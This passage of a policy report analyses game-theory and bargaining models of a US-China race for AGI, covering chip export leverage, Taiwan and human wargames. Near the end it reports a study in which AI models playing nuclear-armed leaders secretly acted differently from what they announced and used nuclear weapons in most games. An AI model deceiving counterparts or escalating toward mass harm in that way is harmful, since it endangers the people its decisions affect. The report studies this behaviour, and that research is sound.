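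The danger can even speed up the race if each country thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a government believes that its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. By its estimate, deploying first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10, that reduction is worth 1, which covers the whole investment. The government would therefore want to deploy first even if the prize were worthless.

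Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race just by frightening governments. In his model, it would have to lead them to change the rewards and penalties. But a disaster could also show governments that their systems were less safe than they had thought. If both governments lowered their estimate of safety from 85% to 50%, the prize needed to trigger deployment would rise from 1.18 to 2.

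Nuclear deterrence works differently because weapons that would survive a first strike make waiting safe. The losses from nuclear war therefore count only against attacking and do not cancel out. Suppose a first strike has a 10% chance of destroying the enemy's weapons. The attacker loses 1 unit by launching it and another 10 in the war that follows if it fails. The prize for success would have to be worth at least 100 units to justify the attack. If the attacker would lose 100 units in the war, the prize would have to be worth at least 910.

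Tan describes an AGI race in which a country that waits will be dominated if its rival's system works, and ruined if that system fails. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, in January 2026, he called mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition" of such a race. MAIM is partly an attempt to make waiting safe again by giving the country that is behind a way to stop the leader.

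The size of the catastrophe cancels out because Tan compares leading and following at a single moment, with the same chance of a safe system in both cases. But he also assumes that safety improves with research time. If one country's restraint led its rival to wait too, the chance of catastrophe would fall for both, and its size would matter again. Tan leaves the full value of waiting to future research.

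Tan explains the difference from the RAND result in a similar way. Abraham and colleagues study countries that can still choose whether to race, while the countries in his model take the rival's acceleration for granted. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no AGI race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. If that is still true, Tan's model describes a situation that the two governments can avoid.

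### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a more hopeful answer. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two countries choose once between racing and pausing, and four variables affect the choice:

- The capability gap is how far one country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. The loser of a safe race receives 1 − W, so it gets nothing if W is 1.
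- The cost of losing control, C, measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Uncertainty determines how reliably the faster or more capable country wins.

In the model, a pause means slower, safer development, after which one country still reaches superintelligence. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a country that wins after pausing has none. The 15% is a judgment that draws on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

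Pausing while the rival races is less hopeless than in Tan's model, because the pausing country may still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe. The danger therefore doesn't cancel out completely from the comparison between racing and pausing, and a high enough C makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does.

The model produces four "worlds". The table applies the formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. The country with a clear lead would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice.

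| World | What happens | Evenly matched countries | One country clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on expectations | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

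If one country has a clear lead, both can pause without trusting each other, but only if the potential catastrophe is bad enough to deter the laggard from racing. In the Subversion world, the leader would rather be careful than race to protect its lead, and the laggard takes advantage of this caution. A deal would then have to offer the laggard something in return for pausing.

The other variables can matter as much. If the loser of an even race kept 30% of the value of winning, the two boundaries would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty would lower them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a lone racer would then win only 68% of the time instead of 82%. Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty variable as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But one country always builds it in their equations, so the variable measures doubt about who will win.

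They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, which would make a pause more likely. They cite warnings from scientists, the new AI safety institutes and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is proved safe. Little of this evidence concerns China's leaders, whose estimate matters just as much.

### A worked example

A small example, made for this report, shows why the models disagree. Each country chooses to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. If both pause, there is no risk of catastrophe.

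If both countries pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A country that races against a pausing rival wins safely with probability 0.765 (0.85 × 0.9), so its expected payoff is 0.765 − 0.15C. This is above 0.5, making racing the better choice, if C is below about 1.77 (0.265 ÷ 0.15).

When the rival races, the results depend on whether a second racer adds to the danger. In one version, the total risk of catastrophe stays at 15%. In the other, each racer has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 − (0.85 × 0.85), or 27.75%.

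| Choice | Rival pauses | Rival races, total risk stays at 15% | Rival races, risks compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.085 − 0.15C | 0.085 − 0.15C |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.361 − 0.2775C |

In the middle column, 0.15C appears in both rows and cancels out (Tan's cancellation), so racing is better by 0.34 however bad a catastrophe would be. In the last column, racing adds 12.75 percentage points of risk and about 0.276 in expected winnings, so pausing is better if C is above about 2.17 (0.276 ÷ 0.1275).

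If C is below 1.77, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a deal needs penalties or rewards. At C = 1, for example, breaking the deal raises a country's payoff from 0.5 to 0.615. A penalty above 0.115 would prevent this if it were certain, but if inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be above 0.23.

If C is above 1.77 and a second racer adds no risk, the countries are in a trust game. A deal can work without penalties if each country is confident enough that the other is keeping it. The confidence required is about 91% at C = 2, 65% at C = 3 and 22% at C = 10. The danger can therefore make a deal easier to keep, even though it doesn't affect a country's choice once its rival is certain to race.

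If the risks compound, the trust game covers only the range from 1.77 to 2.17. Above 2.17, each country would pause even if the other raced. A deal might still help them coordinate, but neither would need it as a reason to pause.

Under Roussel and colleagues' rule, a catastrophe happens only if a racing country wins. With the same chances of winning, this rule moves the two boundaries to about 1.96 and 21.7. Pausing against a racer then lowers the total risk only slightly, from 15% to 13.5%, so a country would pause only if a catastrophe would be very bad.

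Much therefore depends on how much danger a second project adds. If the first superintelligence could stop all later ones, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes, a second project would matter mainly because it could change who came first. If any system that escaped control could cause a catastrophe, two careless projects would be much more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility as an extension of their model.

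The stability of restraint also depends on the value of a pause. In the worked example, a country that pauses can still win safely later. In the forum post, a pause only preserves the present situation, which is valued at 0, and a country that builds alone is certain to finish first. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, restraint is then stable only if catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, a 10% risk is enough. A deal that promises both countries superintelligence later is therefore easier to sustain than one that rules it out for good.

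### Sharing the prize

Tan proposes changing the payoffs in two ways. The first is a deposit, which an independent custodian would keep if a developer deployed AGI without a safety certificate. Each country considers only its own losses, so the deposit would have to be twice what one country would lose in a catastrophe to make it act as if it also cared about the other's losses. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this much, but smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on a custodian that neither could pressure.

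His other remedy is to share the prize. A follower sure of a large enough share would have less reason to rush. In the earlier example with a catastrophe cost of 10, the required share is 37.5%. Guaranteeing that share raises the prize needed to trigger deployment from 1.18 to 4.71, the level at which deployment would make the two countries better off in total. With a catastrophe cost of 100, the required share is about 48%. It never exceeds half, because with equal shares neither country gains by going first.

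The same remedy works in the other models, raising the value of second place in Abraham and colleagues' model and reducing the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model. In the worked example, suppose the winner of a safe race keeps 0.6 and gives the loser 0.4. A lone racer's expected payoff then falls to 0.493, even before subtracting the loss from a catastrophe, which is just below the 0.5 from a mutual pause. A 60–40 split therefore removes the reason to break a deal at any value of C, though a country that expected its rival to race would still race too.

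Nobody could enforce a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, or a promise of restraint, against a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Military dominance is also harder to share than money or medicines, because it gives one country control over the other. Benefits that arrive before the race ends are more convincing, and Washington could offer access to American chips for as long as China needs them.

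### How time changes the incentives

A real race would last for years, and each country could respond to what the other did. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to many rounds, with AGI possibly arriving in any of them. Until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. These earnings can support restraint, because a country that breaks the deal may lose them for a long time.

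In the earlier example, accelerating alone is worth 3.2. If the shared cost is 2, the net gain from breaking the deal is 1.2, but the country receives it only when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, restraint is stable as long as it earns at least 0.13 more per round than accelerating alone. Trade benefits that stopped after a violation could supply that margin. If the chance is 50%, the margin must be at least 1.2, so the same trade benefits would become less effective as AGI approached.

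A pause could also weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a leader. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from discoveries that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, those discoveries run out and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a secret project would need to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.7 months.

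The leader must discover a violation in time to restart its own work. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries did matching safety research that each could check, the pause could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would prevent an agreement.

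These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. In that scenario, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. More Chinese chips could therefore make a pause harder to maintain even if China wanted one just as much.

Better information about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. Tan expects good monitoring to calm both sides while AGI is far away, because each can see that it has time. But when AGI is close, a country that sees it is about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar danger when competitors know exactly how capable their rivals are. Inspectors would provide assurance with less of this risk if they confirmed that a country was obeying a limit without revealing how close it was to AGI.

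Repeated play doesn't always encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, models a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the equilibrium in a single round is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game and adding powerful new weapons or preemptive strikes made the rivalry worse. Cooperation became possible when Root added risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

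### Assumed payoffs and single-minded states

No one has measured how bad American or Chinese leaders think losing the race would be compared with a catastrophe. Researchers choose these values themselves, and their choice can determine a model's result. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability, and the formula includes no penalty for a catastrophe, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. Adding a penalty could change that result, as it does in the worked example.

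The payoffs also reflect political judgments. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute argues that AI development looks like a race if it will produce a weapon more important than nuclear arms, or if the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival like the Second World War. Someone who sees the contest as more like the Cold War would assign a much less severe payoff to losing.

The three main models treat each country as a single decision-maker. In practice, companies compete, agencies have different aims and an American president must think about the next election. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such short-term interests may conflict with a country's long-term ones. A government that wants to pause might therefore fail to, because it can't control a leading company or because the opposition promises to resume the race.

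Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. Suppose instead that Washington puts C at 3 in the worked example and Beijing puts it at 1. The United States would keep a mutual pause if it trusted China, but China would gain 0.115 by breaking it. Talks about safety might raise Beijing's estimate. Otherwise, Washington would have to offer a benefit that China valued at more than 0.115 and that Washington could withdraw if China raced.

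## Bargaining models: what changes when China no longer needs American chips

The better China could do without a deal, the more Washington would have to offer, because China could hold out for better terms. American control over chips leaves China worse off without a deal, so Washington's bargaining position should weaken if it loses that control. Bargaining theory supports this conclusion, but it also suggests that both countries might then gain more from an agreement.

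### The bargaining range

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to find it. He imagined two people dividing $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with a 50% chance of winning.

Fighting is therefore worth an average of $30 to each person (0.5 × 100 − 20). This is the no-deal outcome, what each side expects to get if talks fail, and neither will accept less. Any division that gives both people more than $30 is better for both than a fight, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. The $40 left after each person receives $30 is the surplus from agreeing.

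Fearon was writing about war. In talks on AI, the alternative to a deal would more likely be a race with some risk of sabotage or war, but his reasoning still applies if the race would leave the two countries worse off in total than a deal would.

Talks can fail even when a good deal exists. If both people are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight after costs, so no division of the $100 will satisfy both. With these costs, the same problem arises whenever each person puts their own chance of winning above 70%. American and Chinese leaders could both be that confident about AI, since nobody can measure its capabilities precisely.

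Sharing information would help, but each side has reason to mislead the other. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Russia would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. China would have a similar difficulty if it told American negotiators that its chip industry was about to catch up, because they would suspect it of exaggerating to get better terms.

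### How chip dependence affects the terms

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI deal is worth 100 to the two countries together. While China depends on American chips, the United States would get 45 without a deal and China would get 15, so a deal creates a surplus of 40. If they split the surplus evenly, the United States ends up with 65 and China with 35.

If China no longer needs American chips, its no-deal outcome rises to 30 because export controls no longer hold it back. The US no-deal outcome falls to 35 because the US lead is smaller. The surplus from a deal is now 35, and splitting it equally gives the US 52.5 and China 47.5.

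Near-equality could also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a narrow lead gives up some safety to protect that lead. Suppose the extra danger lowers both no-deal outcomes by 10.

| Situation | US without a deal | China without a deal | Surplus | Split (US to China) | Each side's gain from agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China depends on American chips | 45 | 15 | 40 | 65 to 35 | 20 |
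| China is independent | 35 | 30 | 35 | 52.5 to 47.5 | 17.5 |
| China is independent and the race is more dangerous | 25 | 20 | 55 | 52.5 to 47.5 | 27.5 |

The American share is always 50 plus half the difference between the two countries' no-deal outcomes. A danger that harms both countries equally if there is no deal therefore leaves the terms unchanged, but it gives both more reason to accept them. China's independence from American chips, by itself, reduces the surplus from a deal by 5. Both countries gain more from agreeing than they did before only if the added danger lowers their combined no-deal outcomes by more than 5.

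When China no longer needs American chips, Washington's share falls from 65 to 52.5, whether or not its gain from agreeing grows. That gain is larger in the last row only because Washington would have so little without a deal.

The even split is an assumption. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) describes a simple game in which one state makes a single offer, gives its rival just enough to prevent a fight and keeps the rest. If the United States could do this, it would get 85 while China depended on its chips, and 70 or 80 afterwards. If China could do it, the United States would get only its no-deal outcome, which falls from 45 to 35 or 25. China's chip independence hurts the United States in every case, but how much depends on each side's bargaining power.

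### Why chip leverage wears out

Global markets often run through a few central companies, and governments with authority over those companies can use them against other countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A government uses the chokepoint effect when it cuts a rival off from something it needs, and the panopticon effect when it collects information that passes through the companies. American chip controls mainly use the chokepoint effect, though officials can also learn from sales records who is buying.

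A chokepoint works only if the buyer has no good alternative supplier. Oil is a poor one because many countries sell it. In *Foreign Affairs*, Edward Fishman argues that a country needs a near-monopoly, not just market leadership. He says that one American company, Nvidia, has more than 85% of the AI chip market. But this bargain depends on whether Chinese buyers have a good substitute, and China could stop needing Nvidia even while the company's worldwide share stayed high.

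Using a chokepoint also encourages the target to escape from it. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop radio. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers. Farrell and Newman think this led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips and to consider the need to make its own.

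Marina Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, describes the same process in AI. She reports that DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to work closely with Chinese chips. China is not yet fully independent because it still needs foreign lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. In the example, a China halfway to independence would get about 41 of the 100.

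Washington therefore can't keep the 65–35 split just by refusing to sell chips. A refusal makes China's no-deal outcome worse now but is likely to improve it later. Generous sales might keep Chinese customers using American chips for longer, but they would strengthen Chinese AI in the meantime.

### The timing problem

A country has reason to delay a deal if it expects to grow stronger, and to settle early if it is losing leverage. To see how much this matters, suppose that the 100 is an annual value, that Chinese chip independence is five years away, and that the terms of any deal are permanent.

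If China signs today, it gets 35 a year. If it waits, it gets 15 a year for five years and 47.5 a year after that. By waiting, it gets 100 less in total over the first five years and then 12.5 more each year, so it breaks even 13 years from now. A Chinese government that planned more than 13 years ahead would turn down the offer of 35 a year.

Washington loses by waiting in both periods, so it should be willing to make concessions for an early deal. Over 20 years, waiting would give the United States an average of 50.6 a year and China 39.4. If they signed today and split the remaining 10 evenly, the United States would get 55.6 and China 44.4. Washington would lose more than 9 of its original 65 only because both governments expected China to catch up.

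Regular renegotiation would reduce this problem. If the terms could be renegotiated after five years, China could accept 35 now without giving up 47.5 later. It would then have little reason to wait, unless the deal slowed its chip industry by filling Chinese data centres with American chips. But Washington would know that its terms would get worse.

This can create a commitment problem, in which an agreement that both sides want today fails because one will later have the power and the reason to break it. A declining state may then prefer to act while it is still strong. Fearon argues that it may do so even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to the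 promise.

Powell showed that a shift in power is certain to make bargaining fail if both sides care enough about the future and the rising side's no-deal outcome increases in one step by more than the whole surplus. In the example, China's no-deal outcome rises by 15 and the surplus is 40, so a peaceful settlement remains possible.

Suppose Washington could secure its 45 permanently by sabotaging Chinese AI now. After independence, China would accept no less than 30, which leaves up to 70 for the United States, so a deal could still be better for Washington than sabotage. But if independence raised China's no-deal outcome by 45, to 60, at most 40 would be left for the United States, and Washington would do better to sabotage now.

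A smaller shift could also tempt Washington to sabotage if it expected China to take everything its new strength allowed. With an even split, Washington gets 52.5 once China no longer needs American chips, more than the 45 it could secure by sabotage. But if Beijing could push Washington down to its no-deal outcome of 35, sabotage might look attractive.

China could make up for that by offering better terms in advance. During the five years before independence, it could let Washington have up to 85 a year, which is 40 more than sabotage would secure. Over five years, the extra 200 would offset a later loss of 10 a year for 20 years. A sudden change leaves no time for such concessions, which is why large, rapid shifts are the dangerous ones in Powell's model. By this reasoning, a slow and visible expansion of Chinese chip factories is less likely to provoke a crisis than an unexpected breakthrough.

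A rising state can also reassure its rival by limiting its own strength. China could, for example, cap its output of advanced chips or agree to keep buying some of them abroad. After years of foreign export controls, it would probably want large concessions in return for either.

These models may overstate the likelihood of conflict. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon notes that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain with theories that attribute such conflicts to the impossibility of trusting the other side.

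### Why inspection can expose too much

Inspection could ease the commitment problem, since a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Yet arms control agreements are unusual. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because two requirements often conflict. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping the deal, but not so much that their own government gains a military advantage. In their model, if inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

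They cite Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers successfully limited large warships, which spies could count without the other side's cooperation.

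The conflict between the two requirements is worst when the item being limited is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to civilian equipment. At least the last of these applies to AI chips, because the same data centre can serve factories or train a military system. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that governments don't want to limit valuable civilian uses to control military ones.

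In the second row of the table, suppose that inspectors' knowledge of Chinese data centres would also help American forces attack them. If this raised the American no-deal outcome from 35 to above 52.5, Washington would do better to use the knowledge than to keep the deal, unless China gave it a larger share. If the outcome rose above 70, no division would satisfy both countries. An independent Chinese chip industry would probably also have more industrial secrets for inspectors to see.

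Such rivals do sometimes reach agreements. Uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make them possible, according to *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book.

### Paying for a deal without chips

Once Chinese companies make equally good chips, Washington will need something else to offer, and to withhold if China breaks the deal.

Suppose limits on AI would by themselves leave an independent China with 35 of the 100. To bring it up to 47.5, Washington would have to add something worth 12.5. Governments often settle disputes by linking them to other issues or by paying the other side. Fearon mentions that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

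A good incentive would be valuable to China, come in instalments, be easy to stop after a violation and do little to strengthen China's most advanced AI. The table is an inference from these requirements, since bargaining theory doesn't determine which incentive would suit an AI deal.

| Payment | Value to a China that makes its own chips | How easily Washington can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | Low | Easily |
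| Tariff cuts | About the same as before | Easily, at some cost to American buyers |
| Access to American AI models | High only if they are clearly better than Chinese ones | Very easily, if the models stay on American computers |
| A share of the benefits of advanced AI | Possibly very high | Easily before delivery, but not afterwards |
| Security assurances | Possibly very high | Too easily to be reassuring |

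Tariff cuts would keep their value even if China no longer needed American chips. But Fishman uses American tariffs as an example of weaker leverage, because the United States has no near-monopoly to exploit. Chinese exporters can look for customers in other countries.

Access to AI models would be worth most if American companies moved far ahead, which is less likely once China has enough chips of its own. Chinese companies might also be reluctant to build their businesses on a service that Washington could cut off, as it has already done with chips.

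Shared benefits, such as new medicines or a portion of the profits, could be worth more to China than any trade concession, and a promise not to attack Chinese data centres could also be very valuable. But nobody could make a dominant United States keep either promise.

Washington could also offer to limit American AI. Those limits would make China safer regardless of who made its chips, and China could drop its own limits if the United States broke the deal. Matching limits are therefore likely to become a larger part of any bargain as American chips lose their value to China. They would also be Washington's largest concession, because it would be giving up part of its lead.

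Chips offered as a concession make the recipient stronger in the next negotiation, a disadvantage that tariff cuts mostly avoid. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Both countries suffered heavy losses in the war that followed.

Such concessions need not lead to conflict if they are small. Powell describes an earlier model by Fearon in which two states never fight as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly. In Powell's own version, if fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake, war is certain only if a single concession raises a rival's chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points. While China still wants American chips, Washington can sell them in small batches and watch the results. Handing over the knowledge needed to build the best chipmaking tools would be riskier,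 because the United States could not take it back.

### Would the United States rely more on threats?

It seems reasonable to infer that Washington would be more tempted to threaten sabotage once export controls stopped working, though none of these bargaining models tests this for AI.

Powell describes one way a long standoff can lead to war: a state may decide that deterring its rival indefinitely will cost more than trying to remove the threat. Suppose that competing with China costs the United States 10 units a year for 20 years, or 200 in total. An attack that cost 60 and had a 50% chance of ending the competition would have an expected cost of 160 (60 + 0.5 × 200), which is less than 200.

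The result changes if the attack only delays China. Two years without competition would save 20, far less than the 60 the attack would cost. Sabotaging data centres would probably only delay China, and chip independence would shorten the delay because Chinese factories could replace the destroyed chips. A serious risk of nuclear retaliation would raise the cost of an attack well above 60. Chip independence would therefore give Washington more reason to want a forceful option while making that option less effective.

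In the third row of the table, each side also gains more from agreeing, 27.5 rather than 20. A government that understood the danger of a close race would have more reason to negotiate than before. The risk is greatest if leaders notice they have lost their leverage but underestimate the danger both countries now share.

### Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen tensions over Taiwan, which China claims, and to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. They don't discuss how Chinese chip independence would affect this, so what follows is inference.

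A war would probably stop chip production in Taiwan. China would lose less if it no longer relied on chips made there, including American ones, but the United States would still lose most of its supply of new AI chips. A war could then damage American AI more than Chinese AI, and a Chinese government that feared an American breakthrough might even find that appealing.

In Fearon's $100 game, if one person's cost of fighting falls from $20 to $5, that person's no-deal outcome rises from $30 to $45. The surplus from a deal shrinks from $40 to $25, and splitting it evenly gives that person $57.50. Peaceful settlements still exist, but there are fewer of them, and Fearon suggests that bluffing and mistaken estimates may do more harm when the range of possible settlements is small.

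The effect could be modest. American controls already restrict which chips Taiwanese factories can make for Chinese customers, so China has less to lose there than it would in an open market. Chips are also only part of what China would lose in a war, which would disrupt its trade and could involve American forces. If the United States moved enough chip production home, it would be less vulnerable to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but Beijing might also conclude that Washington had less reason to defend the island.

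### American dependence on Chinese minerals

Fishman estimates that China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which gives it a chokepoint of its own. Farrell's *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that the United States has to defend itself now that other powers can use such chokepoints too.

In the same example, suppose that losing Chinese minerals would lower the American no-deal outcome by 10 and leave China's unchanged. While China still needed American chips, the American share would fall from 65 to 60 and China's would rise from 35 to 40. If China had its own chips but the United States still needed Chinese minerals, China would get the larger share, 52.5 to 47.5.

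If the United States were building its own refineries, China would be the side losing leverage, and it would have reason to reach a deal before they opened.

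## Simulated crises: what wargames show about escalation

The bargaining models assume that leaders can calmly compare a deal with what would happen without one. In a crisis, they might have only hours to decide, with unreliable intelligence about the other side. Researchers study such decisions with wargames, in which people or AI systems play governments and respond to invented events.

### People playing out an AGI race

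*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which groups of players acted as the president's senior security advisers. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had crossed the AGI threshold and asked for direct government support. The players then recommended a response to the president.

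The players' recommendations depended largely on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

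In their summary, Predd and colleagues don't say how many players favoured sabotage, negotiation or delay. They do say that players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, neither of which needs China's consent. The split over safety fits the game-theory models, in which a country that fears catastrophe more has more reason to hold back. But players already held these beliefs before the exercise, so it can't show that changing an official's mind about safety would change the official's advice. China's plan was also scripted, so no Chinese team could accept or reject an American offer.

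Rich Girven of RAND reports that the wider series had reached 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players per session, drawn from government, research and industry. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts its total in the hundreds. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about possible AI futures, usually four rival teams play AI companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States, and respond to each other's moves. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues based their findings on the experience of people who had run the game. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers found that companies generally start to race and stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that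 believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI.

These attacks resemble the sabotage that MAIM predicts. They fit less well with Burdette and Demelash's view that a country is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. But "sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in 20, and facilitators may remember a game with a war better than one without.

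TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The session is some evidence of what an American team might try under pressure, but much weaker evidence of how Beijing would react, because the moderator decided the odds.

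None of these studies compares a China that needs American chips with one that doesn't. Researchers could run the same scenario both ways to see whether American players turn to sabotage sooner when a chip ban would achieve little.

Wargame players may take risks that leaders would avoid, because they don't face the real consequences of their decisions. A president who ordered an attack on a data centre, for example, might lose a city to retaliation. Wargames are therefore more useful for learning which options experienced people consider, and which facts they disagree about, than for estimating the chance of war.

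### Nuclear crises between AI models

AI models can play the same crisis many times at little cost, and researchers can read the reasoning they write before each move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

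On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a harsher one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

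In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. The table shows how often each model reached at least a given level of escalation.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
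| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it twice picked a less extreme nuclear option that the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side feared a first strike.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to every rival model, while with one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened.

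An AI race could have similar deadlines, such as the date when a rival's chip factories are due to catch up. But Payne acknowledges that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate its effect from that of the other details. In some scenarios, the rising power was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Models in those games often produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted, but this is weak support for theories of preventive war because the instructions had suggested the idea.

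Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent retreat. Payne counted 268 moves at the nuclear level, including alerts and threats, where he could observe the opponent's response. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of these moves, and after only 18% of those at or above the tactical threshold. The few threats that worked came from models that had already carried out earlier threats.

If governments behaved as Payne's models did, threats of sabotage would be a poor way to stop an AI project. But MAIM's supporters want the threat to work before a crisis begins, and the models were already in a simulated crisis.

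Claude's opponents usually rated it as credible, but when it played itself, the game still reached nuclear use on turn four and ended on turn seven. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns. But the two games used different scenarios, so the models alone may not explain the contrast.

### One model, three different answers

Models can behave very differently when researchers change the task. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) built *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* from 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, with real countries as the decision-maker, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, models had to recommend one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force,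 or using nuclear force.

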